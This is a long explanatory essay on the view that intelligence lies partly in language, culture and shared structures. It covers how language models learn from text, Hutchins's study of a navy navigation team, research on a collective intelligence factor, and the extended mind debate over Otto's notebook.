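# Intelligence as a property of language and other shared structures, not of individual brains

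## What the claim says, and what would count for or against it

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across varied situations. Psychologists usually measure it one person at a time, and engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly tried to build it one machine at a time. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers think this approach is misleading, because an individual brain does fairly little by itself and most of the ability comes from things a community has built up and handed down, such as numerals, written records, ways of dividing work and, above all, a language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher and one of the view's best-known defenders, told a Harvard audience in 2025 that people can transplant organs and go to the moon, but no one person can do either, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be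 artificial*.

The idea is decades old, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it matter in practice because they learn mostly from text. If a good part of human intelligence is contained in language and writing, a machine that learns from enough text might acquire general ability from it.

### Modular, scalar and durable

If intelligence is modular, it has separable parts, so a person can gain or lose one ability, such as exact counting, while the others stay much the same. Reading shows how such a part can develop. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and until a few generations ago most people could not read, so evolution has had no time to adapt the brain to it. Yet in people who learn to read, one patch of cortex near the underside of the left temporal lobe comes to specialise in turning shapes into words, which means that ordinary brain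 tissue has learned to handle a cultural invention. Agüera y Arcas describes this case in *Generality*, a chapter of the 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, published online by the research programme Antikythera.

The best-known finding on the other side is *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ scores because people who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the rest. This is compatible with the modular claim, because scores can rise and fall together across a population even though a stroke or a gap in teaching can leave someone without one particular skill. Evidence that skills can't be separated even in such cases would seriously weaken the modular claim.

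Defenders of the social view use "scalar" loosely, to mean that intelligence comes in degrees and occurs at several scales, such as a person, a crew or a whole society. The word could also be read in its mathematical sense, as a claim that a single number ranks all minds, including those of animals and machines. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the single number in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, writing that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity".

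Bees illustrate the looser reading. An individual bumblebee has some intelligence: it can learn to pull a string for a sugary reward, and many more bees manage it after watching a trained one. Honeybees also share food within the hive and use the waggle dance to tell each other where to find more, so the hive forages somewhat like one large animal. In *Generality*, Agüera y Arcas treats the hive and the big brain as two ways of adding capacity, each with drawbacks. A single brain can coordinate a movement in a fraction of a second, while a bee may need hours to fly out, come back and dance. The hive therefore does well at foraging from flowers but would do badly at catching prey that runs away. A single number probably couldn't capture these differences.

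The remaining part of the view is about where intelligence is stored. A communicative structure is a shared system through which people pass on and combine what they know, such as a language, a notation, a body of writing or a set of working roles. It is durable if it outlasts the people using it at any one time. Evans and colleagues describe the history of intelligence as a succession of such structures. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which knowledge accumulates over generations without anyone having to rebuild it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy followed, and with them institutions that coordinate people for longer than any one member takes part. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who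 kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and conclude that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

The short essay sketches this argument and relies on other people's research for evidence. The example of the scribe illustrates that a system can achieve something no participant understands. It is less clear that such a system is intelligent, since a grain ledger does one job and intelligence involves varied situations. The claim about durability is easier to defend. In a blog post, the literary scholar Ted Underwood takes up the computer scientist Christopher Manning's remark that humans are not orders of magnitude cleverer than bonobos. Underwood argues that language accounts for the difference in power, because it let people coordinate their behaviour and pass the patterns on, and that writing made those patterns last longer.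 *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that language lets inventions outlast their inventors, so one can recognise intelligence in a species as well as in its members.

### The rival picture

The social view opposes three assumptions that *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) attributes to standard work in psychology and AI. These are that intelligence is individualistic (individual agents have it), general (it is a capacity to perform tasks in any context) and commensurable (one scale can measure all of it).

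Barack, a philosopher, and Jaegle, a researcher at DeepMind, deny all three. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and attribute it to an "agent-in-context", meaning a person, animal or program together with its tools, companions and surroundings. A change of context may change the task itself. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires different mental operations from the same exam without one, and a score on either is a poor guide to performance on the other. They also compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but he would do very badly on a test of what mattered in Fred's world.

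They still allow for degrees, provided that one states the measure, because the ranking can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose there are only two tasks. A specialist scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and an all-rounder scores 0.5 on each. If the first task has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the specialist's total is *w* and the all-rounder's is always 0.5. With equal weights, which is the case Barack and Jaegle describe, the two tie. The specialist is "more intelligent" if *w* is above one half, and the all-rounder is if *w* is below it. Nothing about the two agents determines what *w* should be.

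Barack and Jaegle conclude that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense, is impossible. The social view does not need so strong a conclusion. A language model that translates, writes code and explains tax law with the same fixed weights is general in an ordinary sense, however it is scored. Barack and Jaegle would presumably reply, as they do about existing test suites, that any such collection of tests is just another particular task in a particular context. That seems a fair point about scoring, but it doesn't explain why one model can do so many different things.

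### Where an ability comes from, what it needs, and whose it is

Discussions of intelligence "outside the head" conflate three claims that need different evidence. For example, a woman divides 7,254 by 31 on paper. She sees that 31 goes into 72 twice and writes down the remainder, 10. She brings down the 5 and finds that 31 goes into 105 three times, with 12 left over. She brings down the 4 and finds that 31 goes into 124 exactly four times, so the answer is 234.

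The origin claim is that a woman doing long division on paper owes her ability largely to language and culture. This is hardly in dispute, since other people invented the numerals and the procedure, and a teacher passed them on in words. The support claim is that she also needs outside aids while she works. If someone took the paper away halfway through, she would probably lose her place. The location claim, the strongest of the three, is that the ability to divide belongs to the larger system of woman, numerals, procedure and paper, and not to her brain.

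The origin claim and the support claim can each hold without the other. Someone who learned at school to do sums on paper may practise until she can do them in her head. Her ability still came from school, so the origin claim holds, but she no longer needs the paper. A shepherd with no schooling might work out how to share a flock among four children by laying pebbles in rows. The support claim holds here because the shepherd needs the pebbles, but the origin claim fails because the shepherd learned the method from nobody. Comparing people who grew up with and without some piece of culture therefore tests the origin claim, while removing an aid in the middle of a task tests the support claim.

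The location claim is harder to test, because a person who merely uses paper and a system made up of a person and paper will both fail if the paper is taken away. Barack and Jaegle, who defend a version of the claim, call this the problem of external grounds. A plant cannot produce oxygen without carbon dioxide, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. Defenders of the location claim therefore need to explain why the paper is part of the system that does the division.

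Their answer starts from a simple circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket together have the disposition to light a bulb. No one or two of them have it without the rest, so it belongs to the set of three. The same reasoning applied to a person doing a task would include the notepad, but also the oxygen in the room. So they add the condition that an outside thing counts as part of the intelligent system only if it is not present across different types of task. This excludes oxygen, which is necessary for everything a person does, but allows a calculator, which matters for only some tasks. They do not claim that the rule settles every case, and it has an awkward consequence for anyone interested chiefly in language. Words help with nearly every kind of task, so by this rule language looks more like oxygen than like a calculator.

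One can also accept the origin claim without the location claim, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). He wrote that language in effect joins human brains into a single cognitive system that dwarfs all others, but he called it foolish to think that they form "one gigantic mind, thinking its transnational thoughts". Instead, each brain benefits from what the others have worked out. Dennett borrowed the psychologist Richard Gregory's term for words, "mind-tools", and his comparison with scissors, which take intelligence to design and make whoever uses them more capable. The intelligence still belongs to the person holding them. The extended mind thesis, the boldest location claim, denies this because it holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind.

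### How a model learns from a corpus

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. Its developers collect a corpus, or large body of text, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, and single characters that let the model spell out rare names. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

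The usual penalty for a guess is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes get large penalties. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then train it further, partly on worked examples of useful tasks and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

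Pretraining might produce something like understanding even though nobody tells the model what the text means, because some missing words can't be predicted just by counting which words follow which. Antikythera's *Introduction* to *What Is Intelligence?* gives "Humpty ___" as an example where counting is enough. Completing "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is ___" requires dividing the mountain's height by the thickness of a penny, which gives about 3.9 million. Another blank is for what a grieving woman's friends decided to do after her dog died, and a good guess depends on what the friends think she feels.

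Agüera y Arcas led a team that built next-word prediction for Google's phone keyboard from 2015. He recalls that researchers had long understood that predicting text really well would take general intelligence, and had concluded that text prediction would always be mediocre. Few expected that simply training a better predictor would produce the intelligence. By his account, this happened in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google model that could hold a conversation and pass a range of aptitude tests.

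*Transformers*, a later Antikythera chapter, gives a small example from translation. An English speaker drops a bowling ball on a violin and has to get "it" repaired. In Spanish, the ball is feminine and the violin masculine, and the verb form must agree with the object being repaired. Grammar alone doesn't settle which object that is, so a translator has to know, in some sense, what happens when a bowling ball lands on a violin.

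### From predicting words to modelling the world

*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026; preprint September 2025) turns such examples into a general argument about machines and people.

The case for the claim starts with vocabulary. A word packs a useful way of grouping things into a form that is easy to reuse, and learning a word is far easier than inventing it. Very few people could invent number words, for example, but nearly everyone who grows up with them learns them. A language holds thousands of these abstractions, developed by a great many people over many generations, each keeping, dropping or altering what the last had passed on. A child who learns the language also receives the results of that work.

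The next step in the argument is about prediction. People write about everything from feelings to recipes to scientific findings, and how they see the world shapes what they write. A learner can predict some of this text from surface patterns, such as "morning" after "good". To keep reducing its error across so many subjects, it does best to recover the structure that led people to write those words in that order, including which things cause which. So a sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, ends up with a compressed model of the world as humans see it. Lupyan and colleagues add that, while learning to predict text, models also acquire abilities that theorists had thought a learner needed before it could learn a language. One is systematicity, which means that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary".

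The argument is strongest as an explanation of why text is such rich training material. The step from predicting well to recovering structure is its weak point. Training a model to predict rewards it for finding the real pattern, but also for memorising and for using any shortcut that happens to work on the corpus. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently powerful", and researchers have to test a given model to find out how much structure it has recovered. Extending the argument from machines to people also needs care. Lupyan and colleagues themselves note that the comparison should be tempered because language models see orders of magnitude more language than any person does. Brain scans that show language areas quiet during other kinds of thinking also seem to count against their view. They reply that abilities can separate in the adult brain even if language helped to form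 them.

Lupyan and colleagues propose an experiment that would bear directly on the question. Comparable neural networks would be trained, some on language and some only on nonlinguistic data, then compared on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. If language is not necessary, the networks trained without it should do as well as the others. Lupyan and colleagues expect these networks to match or beat the others at the sorts of intelligence found in animals, but to struggle with reasoning about other minds, with analogies, and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

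This is a prediction, and they report no result. The experiment is at least feasible, because the transformer, the design behind language models, also works on images, so both networks could use the same architecture. Matching their training data would be harder. Video of a city street is full of signs, clocks, queues and tools, so a network trained on it would learn from human culture even with the sound off and the lettering blurred. Its success would count against a special role for language, but not against the broader idea that minds owe their abilities to what other people have made.

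### Up to the authors' level, and past it

The corpus question is whether a learner can obtain general ability from text alone. In *The Model Is The Message* (2022), Bratton and Agüera y Arcas gave an early and fairly confident yes. They argued that working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence takes knowledge of real objects, so a model of language is "forced to become a model of everything".

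Whether text can bring a learner up to the level of the people who wrote it is a separate question from whether text can take the learner beyond them. *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, addresses both. It argues that because models learn from the collective output of huge numbers of people, they already have greater breadth and average depth than any single person. A model can therefore exceed any one author in breadth by combining what many authors know. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika are much more cautious about whether it can exceed all of them in depth. They write that "you can learn only so much from the internet", and that beyond the frontier of what people have written down, learning is inseparable from action and interaction.

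The skill of the people who wrote the training text may not limit what a model can learn from it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports a melting point reads the number off an instrument, but a model that must predict the number has no instrument and would need to know enough about the compound to work it out. In principle, then, the corpus contains problems harder than any its authors solved in their heads. Whether models learn to solve those problems, or only make rough guesses with higher prediction error, is again a question for experiment.

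The cleanest evidence that a model can match the people who wrote its training text would be a base model that has seen only text and performs as well as they do on problems absent from the corpus. The cleanest evidence that a model can surpass them would be a base model that works out something none of them knew. The chatbots people use are weak evidence on either point because their developers trained them further after pretraining, so a success may owe as much to the rewards in that later training as to the text.

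## A ship's navigation team: a calculation no one member performs

The best-known field study behind the social view is Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation teams on US Navy ships. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and experienced racing-yacht navigator, worked for a US Navy research laboratory in San Diego in the early 1980s. In November 1980 he was on a Navy ship studying the people who ran its steam plant when he went up to the bridge and noticed the navigation team. He began studying such teams in 1984, expecting to learn how individuals think at work instead of in a laboratory. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls that he realised how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a group only after his first period at sea.

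The book became the central text of distributed cognition, the study of thinking as work shared among people, tools and records. Hutchins treats the team, its instruments and its charts as one computing system, and describes it in terms that cognitive scientists usually reserve for processes inside one person's head.

### One position fix

Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that one person usually navigates alone at sea. Near a port, the ship has little room to manoeuvre and the calculations may be more than one person can keep up with, so a team takes over.

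Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the navigation team on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the USS *Palau*, as it moves through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people repeat a cycle of work, usually every three minutes. Two of them stand outside with telescopic sights, one on each side of the ship. When a voice on the phone circuit gives the signal, they sight three landmarks the team has already chosen and read off the bearing of each, its direction from the ship in degrees clockwise from north. They report the bearings over the circuit to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter, at the chart, sets each bearing on a protractor with a long arm (the "hoey") and draws a line through the landmark's symbol. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water as a check.

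Suppose the chart has a grid marked in yards. The end of a pier is 4,500 yards east and 3,000 yards north of the chart's corner, and a church tower is 5,000 yards east and 5,000 yards north. The pier bears 090, or due east, so the ship is on the line running due west from the pier, 3,000 yards north of the corner. The tower bears 045, or north-east, so the ship is also on the line running south-west from the tower, as far west of it as south. Since the ship is 2,000 yards south of the tower, it is also 2,000 yards west of it. The two lines therefore cross at the ship's position, 3,000 yards east and 3,000 yards north of the corner.

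Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, even if one of them is wrong. If the sailor outside had misread the tower's bearing as 040, the crossing would have moved about 320 yards east, and nothing on the chart would have shown the error. So the team takes a third bearing. A water tank 1,500 yards east and 4,500 yards north of the corner should bear 315, or north-west, and a line drawn from it at that angle passes through the true position. With the tower misread, the three lines would instead form a triangle with sides of roughly 320, 250 and 230 yards, and the plotter would see at once that something was wrong. In practice the lines never meet perfectly, so the plotter expects a small triangle and treats a large one as a sign of error.

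The plotter next works out where the ship will be at the following fix. Suppose the last fix, three minutes ago, was 800 yards due south of this one. Each knot of speed carries a ship about 101 yards in three minutes, since a knot is one nautical mile (about 2,025 yards) per hour and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. Navigators round this to 100, so the ship has been making 8 knots. If it holds its course and speed, it will be another 800 yards north at the next fix. The plotter marks that spot and can choose landmarks that will be easy to see from it.

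Navigators could also work out the same speed with algebra on paper, a calculator, or a special slide rule. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins uses this comparison to argue that good tools make a task mentally easier. The three-minute rule replaces a multiplication and a division with moving a decimal point, without improving anybody's arithmetic. It works only because the team has settled on a three-minute interval.

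### What each sailor has to know

Some of the jobs require much more understanding than others. To the sailor at the sight, a bearing may be just three digits read off a scale, but the plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction and combine it with two others. Seifert and Hutchins found that the bearing-takers often missed mistakes they could have caught by checking whether the number was a plausible direction, because their job didn't require them to check.

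The teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but members caught and corrected almost all of them, so the errors rarely showed in the final results. Seifert and Hutchins attribute the corrections partly to how sailors get promoted. Novices start by gathering data and later move to the jobs that process it, so the plotter has usually been a bearing-taker and knows how a bearing can go wrong. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculation and only watches the others do it.

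The arrangement survives changes of crew, as the social view requires. When experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them, the team carries on because the roles, the log and the chart stay in place while people learn on the job. Nobody seems to have planned for the order of promotion to match the flow of information.

Individual understanding still matters a great deal. In one exchange that Seifert and Hutchins report, a ship was due west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back at four. The novice marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour, a point so distant that the ship would have needed most of the time just to get there. The right method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position, then halve what remains. If the ship is one hour out, three hours remain, so it can go west for an hour and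 a half and take two and a half to come back. A more experienced sailor spotted the mistake by following the novice's reasoning, and that ability belongs to a person, whatever abilities the team may have.

### The gyrocompass failure

The bearings in a normal fix need no arithmetic because the sights take their scale from the gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north. It is accurate, but *Gyrocompass Error*, a Navy training text from Integrated Publishing, warns that a single power failure can make the whole system useless and leave the navigator with the magnetic compass. This happened to the *Palau* as it entered harbour, after its engineering plant broke down.

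Without the gyrocompass, the sailors outside could report only a landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow. To draw a line on the chart, the team had to convert each report into a true bearing:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the error that the ship's iron causes in the magnetic compass, and variation is the difference between magnetic and true north at the ship's location. Easterly corrections are added and westerly ones subtracted. In a worked example from the Naval History and Heritage Command, a compass heading of 270 with a deviation of 10° east and a variation of 5° west gives a true heading of 275. If a landmark lies 100° clockwise from the bow, its true bearing is 375, or 015 after subtracting a full circle.

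Each bearing therefore needs three additions, so a fix from three landmarks needs nine. A team that works out the ship's true heading once and reuses it needs only five. This shortcut is easy to see on paper, but the crew had to find one like it while the ship was moving up a harbour and the next fix was coming due.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways of ordering and sharing the sums, before settling into a stable routine. The result looked like something a good designer might have drawn up. Some of it did come from deliberate thought, but the division of the arithmetic arose without reflection as each person adjusted to what seemed to be needed at that moment. For example, a sailor might call out a partial total, and a colleague might then start from that total instead of from scratch. After they had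 done this a few times, it became the procedure. Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any participant had discovered it.

### Whose calculation is it?

The study is the clearest evidence for the support claim. The crew needed the chart, the protractor, the phone circuit and one another while they worked, and when one aid failed, they performed worse until they had reorganised. But in open water one trained person can do the same calculation, so the team is necessary only when the fixes come too fast for one person.

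The evidence also supports the origin claim. Hutchins compares the Navy's methods with those of Micronesian navigators, who cross long stretches of ocean without charts. They judge their progress by how the islands beside their route, some of them out of sight or even imaginary, shift against the rising and setting points of the stars. Both traditions solve the same problem. A navigator trained in one could not do the other's job without learning its system, so what navigators can do depends heavily on which tradition they learned.

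People disagree about the location claim, that the ability belongs to the whole system. One objection is that a person's brain still carries out every step. Somebody recognises the church tower, somebody hears the digits, and somebody adds 100 to 275. The chart and the protractor do not calculate anything by themselves. On this view, the team is a set of cooperating thinkers, as Dennett thought of people who share a language, and calling the team itself a thinker counts the same work twice.

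A defender can reply that the same objection would apply to brains, since neurons carry out every step there and nobody concludes that the person does no thinking. The reply has force, but sailors differ from neurons. A senior navigator understands what a position fix is, can do the whole job alone, and notices when a junior has misunderstood it. A neuron understands nothing, so we need the whole person to explain the thinking. What the individual sailors know already explains much of the team's navigation.

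The gyrocompass episode is the best evidence for this view because for a time nobody on the bridge could have described the routine the crew were following. But a pattern can be efficient without any person or group having thought of it. People who cross a field by the easiest route wear a good path into the grass, and few would say the walkers as a group worked out where it should go. The crew's new division of labour may be more like that path than like an idea. Hutchins's conclusion also rests on one incident on one ship, and on his own reading of the recordings.

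In *Book Review* (1997), Graham Button, a researcher at Xerox, admired the description of the work but thought it could do without all the talk of computation and cognition. Sociologists had long studied how people with different roles coordinate, and Button could not see what they gained from calling a division of labour "computational architecture".

Part of the answer may lie in another chapter of the book, where Hutchins simulates communities of simple neural networks on a computer to study how patterns of communication affect what a group can do. More communication is not always better, because networks that influence one another heavily from the start can settle on a shared interpretation before they have taken in the evidence. A group's judgment can therefore improve or worsen even if its members stay the same, and describing each member separately would miss this. A sociologist could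 accept this finding without calling the group a mind.

The sociologist Bruno Latour concluded from Hutchins's book that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals and consists of representations passing from one medium to another. This goes far beyond the evidence. *How systemic cognition enables epistemic engineering* argues instead that Hutchins plays down individuals and how they acquire their skills. That criticism applies more to Latour's version than to the fieldwork, which covers at length how novices become experts. The evidence from the bridge favours a middle position, in which the team has abilities that depend on its organisation and its members do the understanding. Whether a single person's notes can be part of that person's mind is a separate dispute, dominated by a famous thought experiment about a notebook.

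### Can a group have an IQ?

Hutchins's study gives little evidence of whether a crew that fixes its ship's position well would also be good at other tasks, such as settling a pay dispute. To find out whether a group can have a general ability, researchers could give many groups the same varied set of tasks, as psychologists do with individuals.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments together and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28.

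Factor analysis, the technique behind *g*, summarises such a pattern in a single number by finding the weighted combination of tasks that captures the most variation between groups. If five tasks were unrelated, the best combination would capture only a fifth of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, it would capture (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5, or 44 per cent. Woolley and colleagues found that their first factor accounted for 43 per cent and the next for 18 per cent, about the same as in individual intelligence tests. They called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave much the same result.

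The groups in the first study then played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with how well it played, while its members' average intelligence score correlated at only 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members did well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when members shared the conversation more evenly, and when they included more women. Groups with more women seemed to score higher largely because women did better on the eyes test.

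These results suggest that a group's cleverness is distinct from that of its members, but the first study was small. With 40 groups, the difference between correlations of 0.52 and 0.19 is less certain than it looks. The correlation with the eyes test was only about 0.26, so the test accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in *c*.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and for all of the underlying group factor once they corrected for measurement error with a statistical model. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns evenly. If they are right, *c* is mostly the average *g* of the group's members. Their sample was also fairly small once divided into groups, so it can't settle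 the matter either.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, doubted that there was a general factor. They reanalysed the 2010 data along with other published samples and concluded that a single factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also argued that statistical artefacts could produce the appearance of one, for example through low effort, which factor analysis can't distinguish from low ability. If a few groups are bored and put little effort into any of the tasks, they will score badly on all of them, and the tasks will correlate even if the remaining groups have no general ability.

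In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and it predicted performance on tasks they had not used to calculate it. They also found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The pooled analysis largely resolves the concern about sample size, but it is less of an independent check because Woolley and Thomas Malone, both members of the 2010 team, took part in it.

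The pooled result is good evidence that some groups generally do better than others, at least on laboratory tasks lasting a few hours. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the members themselves. One careful study attributes nearly all of it to them, while the larger analysis finds that they contribute less than group process does. The eyes test complicates this comparison because people take it alone and it measures a skill they bring to the group. Evidence about who talks and how the group divides its effort bears more directly on the question of where intelligence is located, because those are facts about the group. Even so, a factor is a pattern in scores, and it can show that groups differ reliably without showing that a group thinks.

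### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single number could rank minds in general. They start from Barack and Jaegle's problem of weights, which is that nobody has a principled way to list and weight all the goals a mind might pursue and the environments it might face.

A single scale of intelligence can work tolerably in one population and fail elsewhere, because it keeps most of the information only when abilities rise and fall together. They may do so among humans taking IQ tests, but there is no reason to expect this across species or between people and machines. A language model that scores above the human average on an IQ test can solve that kind of puzzle, but its score may not correlate with wider abilities as it does in people.

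Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence more "familiar" the more it resembles ours, and more "strange" the less it does. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and odd failures in others. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody takes this as evidence against human intelligence in general. By the same reasoning, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from one impressive score.

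The argument has a limit, because a system that does at least as well as another on every task and better on some comes out ahead however one weights the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases in which each side does better on some tasks, and they expect most cases to be like this. The comparison between a navigation team and a lone navigator is one of them. Near port the team is faster and catches more mistakes, but it has to spend effort on talking, and Hutchins warns that two or more heads are not always better than one. A *c* score may well help predict which of two similar groups will do better on similar tasks, but it can't show whether the *Palau*'s crew was more intelligent than its best navigator, or how either compares with a team of AI agents.

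## Otto's notebook: whether records and words can be part of a mind

Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

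The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers say in a footnote that they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the extended mind thesis. Hutchins treats a whole crew as the unit of distributed cognition, while the extended mind thesis starts with one person and is about how far that person's mind extends.

### The argument from equal function

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining it turned takes about 1,000. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these figures, found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the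 button does. They think the implant's work would plainly count as thinking. The button does the same job, and they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

The story of Otto carries this reasoning over from quick processes to lasting beliefs:

1. A stored piece of information is one of a person's beliefs if it plays a certain role: it is there when the person needs it and, together with the person's desires, it guides what he or she does.
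2. The address in Inga's memory plays that role, so she believes it even when she isn't thinking about it.
3. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference by itself.
5. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even while the notebook is shut, and the entry is part of that belief.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a deeper difference between Otto and Inga than whether the information is stored inside the skin, and Clark and Chalmers consider the likely candidates. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and drinking too much could impair her memory. Otto can't read in the dark, but nobody thinks Inga loses her beliefs when she falls asleep. Looking something up is slower than remembering it, but a woman with a sluggish memory still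 believes what she eventually recalls. Otto also has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga sees nothing when she remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that the Terminator, a film robot, seems to remember things even though its memories appear as a display across its field of vision.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street. Since nothing in his head differs, they conclude that the difference in belief lies in the notebook.

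Most records don't qualify as part of a mind. Otto's notebook does because he almost always consults it before acting when it would help, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he reads without checking. Clark and Chalmers add that Otto consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they doubt that belief always requires this. A tourist who looks up one address in a guidebook has no standing belief about it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions, except for people unusually reliant on computers. They treat the conditions as matters of degree, so some cases may have no definite answer.

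### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, persistent critics of the thesis, object that connecting something to a mind doesn't make it part of that mind. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Extended Mind* (2014) sums up the objection as "coupling does not imply constitution". Adams and Aizawa joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil could think that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician.

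One passage of the 1998 article does invite this objection. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside component lowers a person's performance, just as losing part of the brain would, but this shows only that the person depends on the component. The argument about Otto is better because it doesn't rest on the connection alone. The notebook's entries function as beliefs, and the conditions explain how they come to do so, whereas the pencil does not function as a belief.

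Adams and Aizawa argue that a record can function as a belief without being one, because real thinking requires states with a meaning of their own. The ink in Otto's notebook stands for a street only because readers of English agree on how to use those marks, whereas brain states, they argue, don't get their meaning from anybody's agreement. But it isn't obvious that every part of a thought needs a meaning of its own. A woman who does a sum by picturing the numerals is using marks with a conventional meaning, and she is still thinking. Adams and Aizawa could answer that she understands the numerals, but Otto understands his notes as well. Their objection would be decisive if the claim were that the notebook thinks by itself, but it is weaker against the actual claim that the notebook is part of a thinking person.

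### A notebook that Otto merely uses

The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that the thesis is unnecessary because a more modest one explains as much. On his account, Otto's mind stays in his head but depends heavily on its surroundings, a view called embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two sides disagree about whether any of the surroundings are literally parts of the mind. Rupert can explain Otto's walk by saying that Otto wants to see the exhibition, believes that the address is in his notebook, and looks it up.

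Clark and Chalmers reply that explaining Otto's walk by his beliefs about the notebook takes "one step too many". The notebook would have to appear in the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. The reply works for routine cases. But Otto presumably also pats his pocket before he leaves the house and keeps the notebook out of the rain. Inga does nothing comparable for her memory, and Otto's actions make sense only if he has beliefs about the notebook.

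Rupert also cites laboratory studies of memory. People who have learned to pair "table" with "river" find it harder to learn to pair "table" with "candle", because the old pair interferes. They also remember words better when they came up with the words themselves than when they read them. A notebook shows neither effect, so if psychologists counted it as memory, many of their generalisations about memory would stop being true. A defender of the notebook as memory can reply that these effects are quirks of how human brains store things, and that a person without them would still remember. That seems right about the word "remember", but anyone who makes this reply concedes that Otto's case resembles Inga's only in outline.

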